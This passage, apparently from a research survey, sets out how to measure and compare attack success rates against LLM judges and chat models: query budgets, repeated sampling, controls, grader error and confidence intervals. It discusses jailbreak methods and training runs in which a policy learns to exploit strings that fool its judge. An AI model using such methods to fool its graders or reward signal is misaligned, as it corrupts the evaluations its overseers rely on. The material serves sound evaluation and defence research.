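| Added text | The number of words or tokens the attack inserts |
| Access | None, the judge's scores or verdicts, or its weights |
| Knowledge of the prompt | None, part or all of the judge's instructions |

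An attacker can screen candidates with another model and send the judge only the most promising, so the number of queries can be smaller than the number of candidates. A comparison run in both orders counts as two queries, and a majority vote over five verdicts counts as five.

Attacks differ greatly in how much computation they need. *Position*, a critique of safety testing, gives two examples from attacks on chat models (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2026). GCG uses a model's weights to search for an effective string, and with its usual settings it needs 256,000 forward passes through the model for each request. PAIR uses a second language model to keep rewriting the prompt, and it needs at most 60 responses each from the target, the rewriter and the grader.

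With images, researchers can limit how far the altered pixels move from the original. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolbox for testing chat models, points out that text has no natural equivalent, because an attacker can usually write almost anything. A limit on length is a partial substitute. Yang and colleagues also found that all their judges favoured longer answers, so a long addition may raise a score by its length alone.

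Li and colleagues divide attackers into those who work from indirect cues, such as the judge's scores, and those who know the evaluation prompt and scoring rules and optimise against them. Reporting access to the judge separately from knowledge of the prompt is clearer, because someone can download a public judge's weights without knowing what prompt a benchmark uses with it.

Unequal budgets can distort a comparison even within one study. Yang and colleagues gave their own attack and other search methods 25 interactions with the judge, but gave inserted instructions only one. Their attack raised scores the most, but it is unclear how much of its lead over inserted instructions came from the 24 extra tries. Their comparison with randomly chosen edits is fairer because both methods had 25 rounds. In a peer-review test with DeepSeek-R1 as the judge, the average score rose from 5.67 to 7.31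 with random edits and to 7.63 with edits chosen by their learning program. Random edits therefore achieved more than four fifths of the gain without any learning about the judge.

### Finding an attack and using it

*AdversariaLLM* records queries, elapsed time and arithmetic operations, and it counts the resources used to find an attack separately from those used to carry it out. GCG uses a lot of compute to find one string and then needs few responses from the target. Best-of-N jailbreaking, which makes small random changes to a request until one version works, uses almost no compute for the search but needs many responses.

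Which attack needs fewer queries depends on how many answers the attacker has, so a single total is not enough to compare attacks. Suppose a universal phrase takes 50,000 judge queries to find and then works with one query per answer. A second attack needs no preparation but takes 40 queries per answer. If both succeed equally often, the second needs fewer queries for up to 1,282 answers, and the phrase needs fewer beyond that. A student with one exam answer would choose the second attack, and a company submitting thousands of answers to benchmarks might prefer the phrase.

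### What repeated tries achieve

If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With p at 1% and k at 100, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

The formula applies to one answer at a time. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan et al., 2025) explains why an average over many items rises more slowly. Suppose an attack works 10% of the time on a tenth of the answers and never works on the rest. Its average success rate per try is 1%, but after 100 tries it has succeeded on only 10% of the answers. In jailbreak data from chat models, each request followed the formula, but the average usually rose much more slowly because some requests had tiny chances of success.

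Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use this variation to forecast success at large budgets. They assume that the items' success probabilities follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. If S(n) is the share of items on which the attack succeeds within n tries, then for a larger budget N

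$$S(N) \approx 1-\bigl(1-S(n)\bigr)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where α comes from fitting the distribution to the first n tries. If an attack succeeds on 60% of items within 100 tries and α is 0.4, the forecast for 1,000 tries is 84%. In their tests on chat models, forecasts from 100 tries to 1,000 were wrong by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method.

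All of this assumes that tries are independent. If a judge always gives the same verdict on the same text, resubmitting a rejected answer 100 times achieves nothing. Near-copies of one string tend to succeed or fail together. An attacker with a fixed list of eight strings can make only eight different tries.

An attacker who learns from each reply can do better than the formula predicts. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li tested AI agents against attackers that read each response before writing the next message. The attackers succeeded 0–1% of the time with their first message and 8.3–19.0% within 15 rounds. But with 15 independent tries at a 1% chance each, at least one would succeed 14% of the time, so learning may explain only part of the increase.

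Beyer and colleagues warn that extra tries also create more opportunities for labelling errors. If a checker wrongly counts 0.5% of failed tries as successes, 100 tries will produce at least one false success on about 39% of answers.

### A training run as a budget

Each training run by Lyu and colleagues gave the policy 76,800 tries with feedback, meaning that the judge's verdict on each answer affected what the policy wrote next. Their test of each judge before training took only 6,594 verdicts (14 strings on 471 problems). The training runs were still small, averaging 4.8 hours on a single GPU.

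The budget looks smaller when counted per problem. A run drew 9,600 prompts from 2,229 problems, and each problem received about 34 answers on average. The policy can do more with those tries than a person could with the same number against one answer, because a pattern that earns reward on one problem also appears in the policy's answers to others. In the main runs, the patterns that the policy exploited first collected rewards, on average, 1.2 to 2.6 times as fast as their initial exposure implied.

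Even this budget wasn't enough for the policy to exploit any of the 14 patterns in a run without planted patterns, where only five answers matched any of them.

Lyu and colleagues also used the budget to decide which judges to train against. Qwen3.8-27B accepted "Thought process:", the string that fooled it most often, on only 1.5% of problems. Even if the policy produced that string as often as the most heavily planted versions of the policy did, it would earn fewer than 0.17 rewards per step at first, or about 50 over the run. Exploited patterns had needed at least 234 rewards, so the researchers left this judge out. A longer run probably wouldn't change the outcome, because GRPO makes a pattern rarer if the judge accepts it less often than the policy's other answers.

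Forecasts from small samples are also less reliable when the judge is used for training. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how risks grow between a small test and large-scale use, but it assumes that later queries resemble those in the test. That assumption may not hold in training, because the policy's answers change in response to the judge's verdicts.

### Success at equal budgets

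*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compares 11 attacks on chat models by giving each the same number of calls to the target model. It measures the budget in calls because every such attack needs them, providers limit them, and anyone can count them. Outsiders can't measure the computation inside a closed model.

For n requests and a budget of B calls per request, the success rate is

$$S(B)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i(B)$$

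where sᵢ(B) is 1 if the attack on request i succeeds within B calls and 0 otherwise. Testing stops at the first success. One run with a limit of 100 calls therefore gives the success rate for every smaller limit too, and plotting these rates produces a curve of success against budget.

Which attack appears stronger can depend on the number of calls allowed. On Llama-3.1-8B, an attack called TAP, which uses a second language model to search for effective prompts, led best-of-N by 60.5% to 43.5% at five calls. At 100 calls, best-of-N led by 96.0% to 91.5%. The second gap is only nine requests out of 200, so chance may explain some of it, but best-of-N clearly gained more from the extra calls. The result also depended on the target model, as TAP still led on GPT-4o at 100 calls, by 85.0% to 54.5%. Feng, Liu and others saw a similar reversal on GPT-4.1-mini, where an attack that was weaker on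 the first try overtook another by the fifteenth.

He et al. count calls to the attacker's own helper model separately. ReNeLLM, which also rewrites requests with a language model, succeeded on 98.7% of requests on average and needed only 3.9 target calls. But it often rewrote a request several times before sending it, so counting only target calls greatly understates how much computation the attack used.

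Beyer and colleagues recommend comparing attacks either at the same budget or at the same success rate. A curve of success rate against budget allows both comparisons. It also shows that GCG, which looks very compute-intensive because researchers usually run it for many steps, can achieve a substantial success rate with far fewer.

### Best, mean and combined success

Many attacks have settings, such as the prompt template or the number of rounds, and these can matter as much as the budget. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) argue in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* that researchers should publish three rates: the best setting's success rate, the mean over all settings, and the share of requests on which at least one setting succeeded. They tested PAIR and bijection learning, which disguises a request in an invented code, on 100 harmful requests to chat models.

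| Attack and target | Settings | Best | Mean | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 9 | 69% | 39.7% | 88% |
| Bijection learning, Mistral-7B | 36 | 81% | 15.9% | 100% |
| Bijection learning, Llama-3.1-8B | 36 | 17% | 2.7% | 43% |

They also measure how unrepresentative the best result is by dividing the gap between the best and mean results by the best result, which gives 0.42 for the first row and 0.80 for the second.

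The mean success rate depends on which settings the researchers include. On Mistral-7B, 15 of the 36 bijection settings never worked. Leaving them out would raise the mean from 15.9% to 27.3% without changing the best or combined rate. A mean is therefore useful only with a full list of the settings.

The combined rate has a different problem, because an attacker who tries 36 settings also gets 36 attempts. Maple and colleagues conclude that different settings expose different weaknesses, but the extra attempts may explain much of the gain. With three rounds, PAIR's three templates succeeded on 53%, 55% and 69% of requests. If their successes were independent, at least one would work on 93% of requests, more than the 88% they achieved together. Comparing that 88% with the result of running the best template three times would show whether different templates add anything.

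The mean rate describes an attacker who picks a setting at random, the best rate describes one who can tune the attack beforehand, and the combined rate describes one who can try every setting. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), which examined defences for image classifiers, recommends running many attacks and counting the most effective one on each image, which is close to the combined rate.

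### From chat models to judges

Both *Fair ASR* and the study by Maple and colleagues tested attacks on chat models, not judges. Their accounting also applies to judges because it requires only a target the attacker can query, a limit on the number of tries, and a criterion for success. With a judge, the attacker alters an answer instead of a request, and the attack succeeds if the judge accepts an answer that is wrong according to the reference label.

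However, the curve means something different for attacks on a judge. Someone trying to get a harmful response from a chat model needs only one success and can discard the failures. Someone entering a benchmark may have only one official submission. If the judge's verdicts are private, 99 more tries don't help, and the success rate on the first try matters most.

Calls to the official judge may also be the wrong thing to limit. Someone who knows which public model and prompt a benchmark uses can run a private copy and call it as many times as their computing resources allow. The official judge's records will then contain only the final submission.

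In training, a pattern may need to be rewarded hundreds of times before the model learns it, so the attack doesn't end at the first success. A curve that stops there doesn't show how often the judge would reward the same pattern again. Developers also need the expected number of rewards per step, as in exposure, and the length of the run.

### A template for reporting

Besides the curve, a report should state the stopping rule, the attacker's access, whether the attack adapted to the defence, and which data the researchers used to find the attack and to test it. *Obfuscated Gradients* defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is complete, by someone who knows how it works. If the developers then change the defence, they need a new adaptive attack.

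Researchers should find an attack on one set of answers and test it on another, because the best of many candidate attacks scores well partly by luck. Jain and colleagues, for example, provide 10 scenarios for development and keep 21 for evaluation. Tamber and colleagues split their unrelated sentences into one set for hardening models and another for attacking them.

The entries below describe an invented test of a judge that compares maths answers with a reference solution.

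| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Success criterion | The judge accepts an answer that an exact check marks as wrong |
| Access | Accept or reject verdicts only; the attacker knows the full prompt |
| Limits per answer | 100 queries, 300 candidates and 30 added words |
| Cost of finding the attack | 5,000 queries and 6 GPU-hours |
| Stopping rule | First acceptance or 100 queries, whichever comes first |
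| Adaptation | Yes; the researchers designed the attack after the judge's prompt was final |
| Data | 100 problems for finding the attack; 200 others for testing, with one wrong answer each |
| Settings | Four; best 38%, mean 22%, combined 51% (up to 400 queries per answer) |

The researchers chose the best setting on the first 100 problems. They used only test answers that the judge rejected without the attack. The curve for that setting follows.

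| Queries allowed per answer | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4% |
| 5 | 11% |
| 25 | 24% |
| 100 | 38% |

With 200 answers, the 95% confidence interval for the last figure runs from about 31% to 45%. The curve also shows that some answers are easier to attack than others, or that the tries aren't independent. If every try had an independent 4% chance of success, the rate at 25 queries would be 64% instead of the observed 24%.

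An attacker with one submission and no chance to practise on that answer would succeed about 4% of the time, compared with 24% for an attacker who could see 25 verdicts first. Resubmitting the 76 successful answers to the judge would show how many succeeded because of a lucky verdict.

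## What should an attack success rate be compared with?

The invented test in the previous section used only wrong answers that the judge rejected without the attack. This excludes answers that the judge would have accepted anyway, but it doesn't prove that the attack caused all of the 38% success rate. Judges sometimes give a different verdict when rerun on the same answer or when someone adds harmless text to it, and the attacker had 100 chances. Researchers can test each explanation with a control.

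### One attack and its controls

Suppose a judge compares 200 pairs of answers and picks the better answer every time. Researchers then repeat the comparisons with different versions of the worse answer. The table gives invented counts of how often the worse answer now wins.

| Version of the worse answer | Comparisons it now wins |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 16 (8%) |
| With neutral text of the same length as the attack | 18 (9%) |
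| Harmlessly reworded | 26 (13%) |
| With attack A | 20 (10%) |
| With attack B | 62 (31%) |

An attack success rate should first be compared with the clean baseline, to exclude answers that win without the attack. Such answers accounted for nearly half of the high scores in the *AdvJudge-Zero* test, and possibly for most of the handwritten sentence's wins in the JudgeDeceiver study.

Repeating the same query shows how many verdicts change by chance. Attack A flips 10% of verdicts, but 8% change when the judge sees the same text again, so the attack itself adds only about two percentage points. Adding neutral text measures the effect of a longer answer, and a harmless rewrite measures general sensitivity to wording. Attack A flips fewer verdicts than the harmless rewrite. Attack B's flip rate is at least 18 percentage points higher than that of any control, so none of these effects can account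 for it.

The last control is needed if the attacker can try several times. If attack B gets 20 tries per answer, the unmodified answer should get 20 tries too.

### How noisy are judges?

*The Coin Flip Judge?* measured noise by having GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare 29 pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict on that pair. The median pair's rate was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but more than a quarter of the pairs had rates above 20%. Setting the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to zero lowered the two judges' averages to 2.8% and 7.9%.

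These figures probably overstate the noise in a typical evaluation, because the study chose pairs of similar quality. It also randomised the order of the answers between repeats, so some of the changes may come from position bias. Zarei and colleagues kept the order fixed and found that GPT-4o-mini changed only 1.6% of its verdicts between identical calls.

The 13.6% is also not quite the right baseline for an experiment that compares one clean verdict with one attacked verdict. If a judge picks answer A 90% of the time and B otherwise, 10% of its verdicts differ from the most common one. But two calls disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), because either call can be the unusual one. Researchers should therefore measure how often two clean calls disagree, and count changes toward the answer the attack favors.

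Noise measured on one task is a poor baseline for another. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested 25 judges, including more recent ones. When choosing between two responses, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Kimi K3 repeated their verdicts about 99% of the time, and GLM-5.2 88%. When rating the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Kimi K3 repeated about 90% of their ratings, and GLM-5.2 only 67%.

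Subtracting the noise can also mislead. Bellibatlu and colleagues reworded the judges' instructions without changing the summaries. Llama 3 8B gave the same coherence rating every time under identical instructions but only 66.8% of the time under reworded ones, a drop of 33.2 percentage points. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, the figures were 67.0% and 61.6%, a drop of 5.4 points. DeepSeek's ratings changed more often than Llama's under both conditions, even though its smaller drop makes it look much less sensitive to wording. A judge that often disagrees with itself has less agreement to lose, so Bellibatlu and colleagues don't interpret the difference when agreement under identical instructions is below 90%. Reports of attacks should likewise give the attacked rate and the control rate as well as the difference.

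### Neutral text and harmless rewrites

Researchers can make neutral text by shuffling the attack's words, which keeps its length and vocabulary. *FlipJev* (2026) did this with text that an automatic search had optimised to change models' decisions. The optimised text flipped 46% of decisions, the shuffled version flipped 4% or less, and the text the search started from flipped none. The effect therefore depended on word order, not just on vocabulary or length. Shuffled text can still include words such as "correct" that might influence a judge, so it helps to test an unrelated sentence as well.

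An attack that rewrites the whole answer has no added text to shuffle, so the control is instead a rewrite that changes the style but preserves the content. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changing only the style of responses could add as much as 24 percentage points to the share of harmful responses that a safety judge missed.

The direction of the effect can also vary between judges. In a side experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, making answers longer without adding information raised their average scores by 0.18 and 0.21 points out of 10 with two judges and lowered them by 0.28 with a third. A fearful tone lowered all three judges' scores by 0.44 to 1.95 points. The control therefore needs to use the same judge as the attack.

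Researchers also need to check that the rewrite is harmless. When Nguyen and colleagues inserted errors into the reasoning, scores fell by 1.12 to 4.53 points. The errors made the answers worse, so at least part of that fall was justified.

### The attacker's full budget without the attack

Nguyen and colleagues also tested the effect of repetition alone. They sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, an old chat model, without any attack. With one response per request, none of their three graders recorded a success. They then collected 100 responses per request at a temperature of 0.8, the default in the software they used. The success rate rose to 100% according to the keyword test, 80% according to a trained classifier, and 50% according to Qwen3-30B with written criteria. They estimated it at about 42% from their own informal reading.

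With the same Qwen3 grader, eight jailbreak attacks on this model had success rates between 0% and 30% when allowed one to 25 responses per request. Repeating the unmodified request used at least four times as many responses, so these results don't show that repetition is better than the attacks. But if researchers compared an attack that used 100 responses with a single unmodified request, they could credit the attack with 50 percentage points that came from the extra tries.

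Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar effect with 160 requests from an earlier comparison of 17 attacks. The earlier study reported a 31% success rate for one unmodified try on Llama 2-7B. When Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 responses per request at a very high temperature, the rate was 83%. The best attack in the earlier study reached 88%, and most of the others were below 60%. The two studies used different graders, so the five-point gap is approximate. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that anyone introducing an attack that allows many tries show that it beats repeated sampling.

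For an attack on a judge, the equivalent control is to submit the unchanged wrong answer as many times as the attacker may query the judge. If every pair in the invented example had an independent 8% chance of flipping on each query, 20 queries would flip 81% of the pairs without any attack. The figure for a real judge would be lower because noise is concentrated in a minority of pairs. For a judge that always gives the same verdict on the same input, random harmless edits are a better control.

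### The grader is part of the measurement

In jailbreak studies, an automatic grader usually provides the reference label, so its errors directly affect the success rate. Let α be the true share of successes, TPR the share of real successes that the grader recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The expected success rate is then

$$\text{reported rate} = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

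Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which an attack succeeds half the time on each of two models. The grader is 80% accurate on both, but it has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30% on the first model, and 76% and 16% on the second. The measured success rates are therefore 60% and 46%, a 14-point gap that comes entirely from the grader.

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* compared four graders with the majority votes of three people on 596 responses. The people considered about 45% of the responses harmful. The last column below shows the success rate each grader would report, calculated from the published precision and recall (the same as the TPR).

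| Grader | Precision | Recall | Success rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.84 | 0.97 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.81 | 0.65 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.94 | 0.17 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.89 | 0.06 | 3% |

The first grader is a model trained for this task, and the other three are general models with a grading prompt. Qwen2.5-7B has the highest precision but misses more than four fifths of the harmful responses. The general models were small, and the study didn't tune their prompts, so larger models with better prompts would probably do better. But the same responses could yield a success rate of 3% or 53% depending on the grader, a larger difference than many papers report between attacks.

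For *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn and others collected 6,642 human labels of responses from four models to unmodified requests and four kinds of attack. An automatic judge had flagged every response as harmful, but only 1,437 of the human labels (22%) agreed. The researchers then tested four other judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. These judges were right less than 60% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Averaging their scores didn't solve the problem, and on some requests the judges agreed almost unanimously on the wrong answer.

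This was an unusually hard test, because one judge had already wrongly flagged every harmless response in it. The judges would have done better on a sample that included plain refusals. Still, flagged responses determine a reported success rate, so errors on them matter most.

An attack can exploit such errors without anyone intending it to. Best-of-N jailbreaking produced up to 10,000 responses per request in this study, and the grader could misjudge each one. In one comparison it had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the grader's precision. Another attack used a judge's verdicts to guide its search, so the search could find ways to fool the judge instead of ways to jailbreak the model. As the attacks progressed, people did not consistently rate the responses as more harmful. The researchers advise collecting several flagged responses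 per request instead of stopping at the first.

If researchers know the grader's error rates, they can rearrange the equation to estimate the true rate:

$$\alpha = \frac{\text{reported rate} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

For the first model in the earlier example, this gives (0.60 − 0.30)/(0.90 − 0.30), or 50%. The correction works poorly when the grader is close to guessing. With a TPR of 55% and an FPR of 45%, the denominator is only 0.10, so an error of one point in the reported rate becomes an error of ten points in the estimate. The TPR and FPR are also estimates from a labelled sample, and *Noisy but Valid* (2026) develops a statistical test that accounts for their uncertainty. Researchers should measure both rates separately for each attack and target model, because a grader can make more mistakes on some kinds of response.

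An exact check avoids most of this problem in tests of judges, but a panel of models and the quality score in RobustJudge's adjustment do not. An attacker's search that also uses the panel may find answers that fool both the panel and the judge.

### When can two success rates be compared?

Chouldechova and colleagues treat a success rate as an estimate of a probability that depends on what counts as a success, which requests the attacker is interested in, and what the attacker may do. Comparing two rates makes sense only if they estimate the same kind of quantity for the same population and both measurements are valid.

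Their main example of success rates that measure different quantities is a study that reported 89% for its own attack and 31% for GCG. The new attack's rate counted the best of 392 responses to each request (eight under each of 49 settings), while GCG's counted a single response. The new attack may be better, but these figures can't show that because the numbers of tries were so unequal.

Even when both attacks use the same requests, those requests may not represent the intended population. In the comparison of 17 attacks, some of the supposedly harmful requests were innocuous, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten requests about political activities and found that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering seven might, and answering two clearly would not. A high success rate on such requests is weak evidence that a model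 is unsafe. For judges, the population is the set of wrong answers. Judges accept a strong model's plausible mistakes far more often than a weak model's obvious ones, so success rates on the two can't be compared.

The third condition, valid measurement, fails when the grader's errors differ between the two attacks or models, as in the example with 60% and 46%. A larger sample doesn't fix any of these problems, because it only makes the estimate of the wrong quantity more precise. These conditions don't matter if the goal is only to show that an attack is possible, since one verified success is enough.

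### How certain is the difference?

Suppose researchers submit 50 attacked answers to a judge 20 times each, and 300 of the 1,000 verdicts are successes. If they treat the verdicts as independent, the 95% confidence interval is 30% plus or minus about 3 points. But if the attack always works on 15 of the answers and never on the other 35, the repeats add no information about answers outside the sample, so the real sample size is 50 and the interval is plus or minus about 13 points.

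Intervals should therefore reflect variation between items, such as questions or answers. Bellibatlu and colleagues used the bootstrap, drawing random samples of whole items with replacement 2,000 times and recording how much the result varied. They kept both orders of a pair together because the two verdicts are related. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), which tests how well LLM reviewers check whether documents are current, likewise calculates its intervals over the 14 clauses in the test. However, the bootstrap can be unreliable with so few items. Based on simulations, Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, advises against bootstrap intervals for tests with fewer than 100 items.

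Arawjo also recommends paired comparisons, which use the same items in both conditions so that differences in difficulty between items cancel out. In the invented example, attack A flipped 20 verdicts and repeating the query flipped 16. Suppose 12 items flipped both times, eight flipped only under attack, and four flipped only when the query was repeated. The difference is two percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −1.4 to 5.4. McNemar's test uses only the 12 items whose outcomes differed (eight plus four). A fair coin would split them at least as unevenly as eight to four 39% of the time, so this is very weak evidence that attack A does anything.

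A few pairs can be convincing if they all differ in the same direction. When Lyu and colleagues compared hard and easy problems, the two runs had different outcomes in seven pairs, and all seven differed in the same direction. Seven tosses of a fair coin would all land the same way only 1.6% of the time. Because this was one of five main tests, they adjusted the figure to 3.1%. Such adjustments matter when researchers test many attacks, since about one in 20 useless attacks will look effective at the usual 5% threshold.

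A result of zero also has a margin of error. Lyu and colleagues tested 14 strings on 471 problems, and Qwen3.8-27B never accepted 12 of the strings. If the true acceptance rate for a string were p, the chance of no acceptances would be (1 − p)⁴⁷¹. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.6%, so the test can't rule out rates below that. The shortcut of dividing three by the number of cases gives the same answer. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* applies this shortcut to drug trials, and warns against concluding that a drug is harmless because no adverse events were observed.

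Whether a 0.6% acceptance rate matters depends on the use. Someone who submits 10,000 copies of the string to a benchmark could get about 60 accepted. In a 300-step training run, the model would be rewarded for the string far too rarely to learn to produce it.

When the reference labels come from a model, the usual confidence intervals don't account for the model's bias. Arawjo found that statistical tests on raw judge scores often give false positives. For many measures of agreement between the judge and people, the risk of a false positive was highest when agreement was "almost perfect", probably because even a small consistent bias looks statistically significant when the judge has little random error.

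Prediction-powered inference uses a small set of human labels to reduce the bias in a grader's success rate. Suppose a grader marks 30% of 1,000 responses as successes. People label a random 100 of them and find 18 successes where the grader found 28. The grader's rate was 10 points too high on this sample, so the corrected estimate for all the responses is 20%. The confidence interval must account for the uncertainty from having only 100 human labels.

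### A baseline for each measure

The baseline can change what a result means even when no attack is involved. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, three LLM judges repeated another grader's errors on a medical benchmark 55.8% of the time, against a baseline of 27.5%. The baseline accounts for about half of the 55.8%, so the figure alone overstates the evidence for shared weaknesses.

| Measure | Matching baseline |
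|---|---|
| Score inflation | The change in score when the judge grades the same answer again, and when neutral text or a harmless rewrite replaces the attack |
| Verdict flip rate | The share of the same comparisons that change to the same answer when the judge sees them again without the attack |
| False-acceptance rate | The share of the same wrong answers that the judge accepts without the attack, or of ordinary wrong answers if the attack replaces the whole answer |
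| Swap consistency | How often the judge repeats its verdict when the order stays the same |
| Cross-judge transfer rate | The success rate of all the tested attacks on the second judge, and the success rate on the first judge when the successful attacks run again |
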